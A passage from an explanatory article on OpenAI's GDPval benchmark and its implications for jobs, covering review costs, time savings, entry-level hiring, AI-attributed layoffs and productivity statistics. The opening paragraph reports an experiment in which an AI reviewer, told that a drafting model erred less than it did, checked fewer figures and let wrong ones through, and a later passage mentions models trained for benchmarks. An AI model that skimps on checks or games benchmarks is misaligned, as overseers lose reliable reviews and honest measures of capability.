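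He tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs another AI had drafted from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. People may behave differently, but someone who has approved twenty good drafts in a row will also be tempted to skim the next one.

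The researchers leave **catastrophic mistakes** out of their cost estimates. Lijo proposes calculating how much a missed error would have to cost to cancel the savings. If GPT-5's proportions still held, about one in 200 of GPT-5.4's drafts would be catastrophic. If reviewers missed all of these, and professionals never made such mistakes themselves, the savings of $209 per task would cover damage of up to about $42,000 per mistake. That may be enough to cover an error in an internal schedule, but it is far too little for a wrong diagnosis.

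### Measurements from real workplaces

The formula applies to a single task that someone has already decided to do with a model. Savings measured across whole jobs are usually smaller, although none of the measurements below isolates the effect of GPT-5.4.

A Danish study by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots saved workers about 2.8% of their hours, or roughly an hour a week (Sumi, 2026, *AI saves about 3% of your hours*). The economists linked surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to payroll records and found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. The study came out in 2025, before GPT-5, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

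*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% reported saving eight hours or more, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. More than half of workers didn't use AI regularly. OpenAI reports a higher figure, 40 to 60 minutes a day for the average ChatGPT Enterprise user, but these users are employees of its paying customers, and the company hasn't said whether they subtracted the time they spent checking the AI's work.

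People's estimates of their own savings are weaker evidence than an experiment, but experiments can also be hard to interpret. Lijo reanalysed a study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which software developers completed 246 coding tasks with or without AI. The same data support a slowdown with AI of 19% or 24%, depending on how the average is defined. AI helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way.

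The best evidence on review comes from software companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' output didn't rise by as much. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

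GDPval's formula assumes that review takes a fixed 109 minutes and that a professional is always available to do it. In these firms, reviewers had more work to check and took longer to check it, which used up part of the time programmers saved. An accounting or law firm could face the same problem if its junior staff produced drafts twice as fast but it had no more partners to sign them off.

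## What does the result imply for automating knowledge work?

GPT-5.4's estimated speed-up of 1.88 applies to a single task that someone has already decided to give to the model. People who cite the 83% as a sign of coming automation usually mean something broader, and they often fail to separate four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What GDPval contributes |
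|---|---|---|
| A model can do a task | Experts' judgements of its work | Direct evidence, for well-specified office tasks |
| A firm will use the model for the task | Records of what firms hand over to models | A weak hint, from one study of usage |
| A job loses most of its tasks | Records of how workers spend their time | Almost nothing, because it tests few of each job's tasks |
| Employment falls | Payroll and hiring data | Nothing |

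Employment can fall even if no occupation loses most of its tasks to automation. If ten analysts each save a fifth of their week, their firm may not replace the next two who leave. Employment can also grow in an occupation that loses most of its tasks, if the service becomes so cheap that many more customers buy it.

### What could happen to the saved time

Suppose that half of a 40-hour week is work like GDPval's, and that GPT-5.4 makes this half 1.88 times as fast. The share of the week saved is:

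share of week saved = share of suitable work × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up) = 0.5 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.88) = 23%

The 20 hours of suitable work now take 10.6 hours, so the whole week's work takes 30.6. Even a model that did the suitable work instantly and needed no checking would save only 50%, because the other 20 hours would remain. Only about a quarter of counter and rental clerks' work is in a form that GDPval tests directly, so the same speed-up would save them about 12%.

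How an employer uses a 23% saving depends largely on how much more work customers want when the price falls. Economists measure this by price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The next table starts with 100 employees producing 100 units of work. It assumes that wages are the only cost, that the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, and that the rest of the job grows in proportion to output.

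| Price elasticity | Output | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 88 |
| 1 | 131 | 100 |
| 2 | 170 | 131 |

The same model could therefore eliminate 23 jobs or create 31. Most people need only one tax return a year, however cheap it is, so faster tax software might mean fewer tax preparers. Demand for legal advice may rise more if prices fall, because many people who could use a lawyer can't afford one.

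Employers can also keep the same people and change what they do. In the example, the work that GPT-5.4 can't help with rises from 50% to 65% of the necessary hours. An accountant might spend the extra time with clients, or on checks that nobody had time for before.

Small employers may have to keep their staff even when AI saves them time. If four accountants at one firm each save 9.4 hours a week, they free up about 38 hours, almost one full-time post, and the firm could cut a job. A firm with only one accountant would save about a quarter of a post and would still need that accountant.

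*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates these effects in an economic model. The model splits the change in a firm's demand for workers after it adopts AI into a productivity effect across the whole firm and changes in each type of worker's tasks. One type of worker can lose tasks to AI while the firm's growth creates jobs for another.

### Scores as an early warning

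Patwardhan and colleagues argue that tests like GDPval can give early warning of economic change. Economists usually track AI through adoption rates, usage and GDP growth, which the GDPval paper calls "lagging indicators". Electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. But researchers can test a model's abilities as soon as it exists.

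The speed of improvement strengthens the case for planning retraining or benefits before unemployment rises. GPT-4o scored 12.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% about two years after GPT-4o's release. A government that waited for unemployment to rise could be years late.

The effects could also arrive suddenly. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand a task over to AI only once the AI's work needs no repair. The best models scored 65% on Epoch AI's tasks. If Hong and colleagues are right, an improvement to 90% might hardly affect employment, while going from 90% to 100% could affect it a lot.

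Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect a delay for a different reason. Joseph Briggs found that automation disrupts few jobs while the economy is healthy and many more in a downturn. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, dropped during four recessions between the early 1980s and 2020 and didn't recover afterwards. Briggs estimated that up to 9% of workers could be displaced during the transition to AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

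No study shows how many jobs are at risk when a model scores 83% on GDPval, or how many more would be at risk at 90%, which limits the test's use as a warning. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so the forecast could still come true, but the political writer Richard Hanania argued in November 2026 that there was hardly any sign of this happening.

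### Models as assistants

OpenAI's writing about GDPval mostly describes models that help people. The paper's abstract discusses savings from models "when paired with human oversight". When it introduced the test, OpenAI wrote that AI could handle routine tasks so people could spend more time on creative work and on decisions that need judgement. It expected this to bring significant economic growth.

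GPT-5.4's score fits this view well, because a model that still loses one comparison in six needs someone competent to check its drafts. Professionals are also responsible for their work, so a client who receives a wrong tax return will blame the accountant even if a program drafted it.

Professionals could lose their jobs even if a person still checked every document. In the GDPval paper, professionals take an average of 404 minutes to do a task unaided and 109 minutes to review a draft. If the drafts were always good enough, a professional could approve about 3.7 of them in the time it takes to do one task unaided. A firm with a fixed amount of work could then manage with far fewer professionals.

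Some people already supervise several AI agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI. The study measures how people use Codex, so it is not evidence about staffing.

### Why faster documents may not change a job much

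The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor has called AI a "normal technology", says AI is shrinking the core tasks of work while the checking and supervision around them grow. He expects AI to do for mental work what cranes did for physical work. Cranes took over the lifting, but people still build skyscrapers. Chicago Booth Review's November 2026 article *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

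Faster drafting matters least where writing the document was never the slow part. If a contract waits three weeks for two companies to agree on a price, drafting it in an hour instead of a day barely changes the closing date. Somebody also has to know what the client really wants, get colleagues to agree and take responsibility for the result. GDPval leaves out most of this work, so a higher score can't show that a model has become better at it.

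Hanania adds less flattering reasons why a manager might keep employees whose reports AI could write, such as wanting people to boss around and someone to share the blame. He offers no data for these reasons, but managers don't always cut costs when they can.

The argument is weaker for jobs that consist mostly of producing documents, and organisations can also redesign jobs around what models do well. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). This is one expert's guess, but he knows the work well. If he is right, the need for coordination may limit staff cuts but not prevent them.

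### The warning against personnel decisions

Patwardhan and colleagues warned in the ethics statement of their paper that people could misuse the results "to make premature claims about job replacement" or to pick out particular roles for automation without context. They added that the results are "not intended to inform or justify personnel decisions", such as hiring, firing, promotion or pay.

The warning has a good technical basis, because an occupation's score on the public tasks depends on five documents, and a manager's own staff may never produce anything like them. A manager also can't use the score to tell a good employee from a bad one. An employer who wants to know whether GPT-5.4 could take over some of a team's work would learn more by trying it on that work for a month and recording how long the checking took.

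The researchers said they would reduce the risk of misuse by emphasising the test's limitations and reporting results with confidence intervals. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.4 had no intervals. LADbible had already turned the 2025 results into a list of the jobs "most at risk", the kind of claim the researchers wanted to prevent.

### Do better scores lead to more use?

OpenAI's December 2026 study, *The demand for frontier intelligence*, is the only direct evidence on whether GDPval scores predict what businesses do. It covers users of OpenAI's plans for organisations, ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise. Newsroom America reported that between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to frontier models (OpenAI's large reasoning models) rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold, so the frontier models' share of requests must have grown about 2.5-fold.

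Much of this growth comes from people choosing a stronger model over a weaker one. The 1.4-fold rise in all requests would better reflect people giving models work that a person used to do, but it counts messages, and a user who has to ask three times to get a usable spreadsheet sends more messages than one who succeeds at once. The starting date may also matter, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and many companies would hardly have used it by the end of that week.

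The correlation of 0.34 between GDPval gains and growth in use comes from comparing departments such as engineering, research and sales. For each department, the economists took GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval and the percentage growth in the frontier models' share of usage.

With only 19 departments, this correlation could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, which includes zero, and it would have to be about 0.46 to be statistically significant. But random errors in the GDPval gains would make a real link look weaker. GDPval has scores for occupations rather than departments, so each department's gain probably depends on a small number of tasks.

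Even a real correlation wouldn't prove that better performance caused the growth. AI companies work hard on programming and data analysis, and technical staff are often quick to try new models, so performance and usage could both rise in the same departments for separate reasons. OpenAI says only that larger gains are "associated with" faster growth. The economists conclude that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but don't capture everything that influences it. Their result is consistent with that conclusion but too uncertain to base a forecast on.

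AI use is spreading, though unevenly. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 25.0% of workplaces now use AI, and another 28.2% expect to within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI is above 60%. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, but use at other organisations was lower and less even.

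### Employment in exposed occupations

The most detailed research on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how much language models could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks.

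They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. The picture is different for people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of other young workers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where people mostly use it to support their own work.

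This pattern fits what GDPval tests. Junior staff often get work that looks like a GDPval prompt, with clear instructions, a set of files and a document to hand in. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over easily checked work that used to justify hiring beginners. They also found that young workers' employment fell in occupations based on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which GDPval mostly leaves out.

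The result also somewhat supports the early-warning view, because ratings of what models can do with individual tasks identified the occupations where young workers later fell behind. The ratings didn't predict that older workers in the same occupations would be unaffected.

The economists don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces the discrepancy between the two sources mainly to education, health care and public administration. Rising interest rates are the best-known rival explanation, but the gap remained after the economists controlled for exposure to rate increases, and it kept widening long after rates peaked.

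GPT-5.4 can account for very little of the gap, because the gap was already 15% in July 2025 and the data end less than four months after the model's release.

A study of job advertisements also links AI agents to slower entry-level hiring. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated each US public company's exposure to agents by measuring how closely its share price moved with weekly agent use. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months. The slowdown was in non-senior jobs, and general AI use had no significant effect once agents were taken into account. But share prices reflect what investors expect, which may be that agents will ruin a company's business. Such a company may stop hiring because its sales are falling, without automating any of its own work.

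Other researchers have reached different conclusions. A Brookings review called the evidence inconclusive. It cited one study in which unemployment rose less in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, and another in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes. These studies use different data and measures of exposure, and most can't track small age groups as closely as payroll records can. The evidence that hiring of beginners has weakened is fairly good, but nobody knows how much of that is due to AI.

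### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That monthly average is about 0.3% of the roughly 1.6 million people US employers laid off for all reasons in September 2026.

The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. It excludes jobs lost when companies stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, which is how most of the adjustment is happening, according to the Stanford study. Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, roughly twice the monthly average of the announced cuts.

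The count can also be too high. Brookings notes that executives have a reason to blame AI, because it sounds better than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm also tracks layoffs, said in April that companies were shifting the money for some roles to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. A company that dismisses staff to pay for computing equipment may honestly attribute the cuts to AI without having automated anything.

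Challenger's monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI is probably a poor measure of what models can do. Employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. Models improved over those five months, so the 97% fall must have had other causes, such as the timing of a few large announcements or a change in the reasons companies gave.

Goldman also estimated that construction jobs connected with data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this number wouldn't give AI's net effect on jobs, because the construction figure is an estimate while the layoff figure is a count of announcements, the construction work ends when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers will become electricians.

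### Why benchmark scores and productivity statistics diverge

GDPval scores rose sixfold in about two years, but world economic growth did not speed up. It averaged 2.9% a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than the 3.2% of the 2010s, according to World Bank figures that Hanania cites. These figures end before GPT-5.4 came out and reflect many things besides AI, but they rule out a dramatic effect from the earlier models.

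Simple arithmetic accounts for part of the difference. Suppose that a quarter of all workers could save 23% of their week, as in the earlier example, but hand over only half of the suitable tasks:

0.25 × 0.5 × 23% = 2.9% of all working hours

Spread over three years, the gain is about 1% a year, which would be valuable but hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity. The quarter and the half are invented, and smaller values would make the effect too small to detect.

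There is good evidence that AI use is still limited. Three-quarters of US workplaces don't use AI, and many people who do use it use little of what it can do. OpenAI found that among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a typical power user used seven times as much of the models' "thinking" capability as a typical user. The company calls the gap between what models can do and what people do with them a "capability overhang". In its report on the subject, it concedes that "improved capabilities alone do not lead to productivity benefits or economic impact", as quoted in heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*. The article objects that OpenAI would profit from more use and doesn't seem willing to accept that AI may not be ready everywhere.

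There is evidence for that objection too. Models do much worse on messier work than on GDPval, so some firms may be right to hold back. Hong and colleagues also suggest that developers sometimes train models specifically for benchmarks, which could inflate scores. For GPT-5.4, the evidence of this is only circumstantial.

Checking uses up some of the gains, as it did at the firms where code reviews became slower. It is less clear whether this happens in other office work. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that the software company ActivTrak found that employees who use AI work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. He reads this as a sign that AI creates extra work, but people with too much to do may simply be more likely to use it.

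Statisticians may also be missing some of the improvement in AI services. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that prices for these services fell by about 10% a year when measured with the method statistical agencies use for software, but by about 52% when adjusted for the quality of the models. If official statistics miss some of this improvement, they also understate the AI industry's real output.

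This explanation has limits. Zhu's adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and the result changed greatly when he excluded benchmarks that models might have seen in training. The price per completed task, which matters more to an employer, had stopped falling because newer models use more tokens. The study covers only the price of AI itself, so it doesn't show that statisticians are overlooking extra work by the accountants and lawyers who use it.
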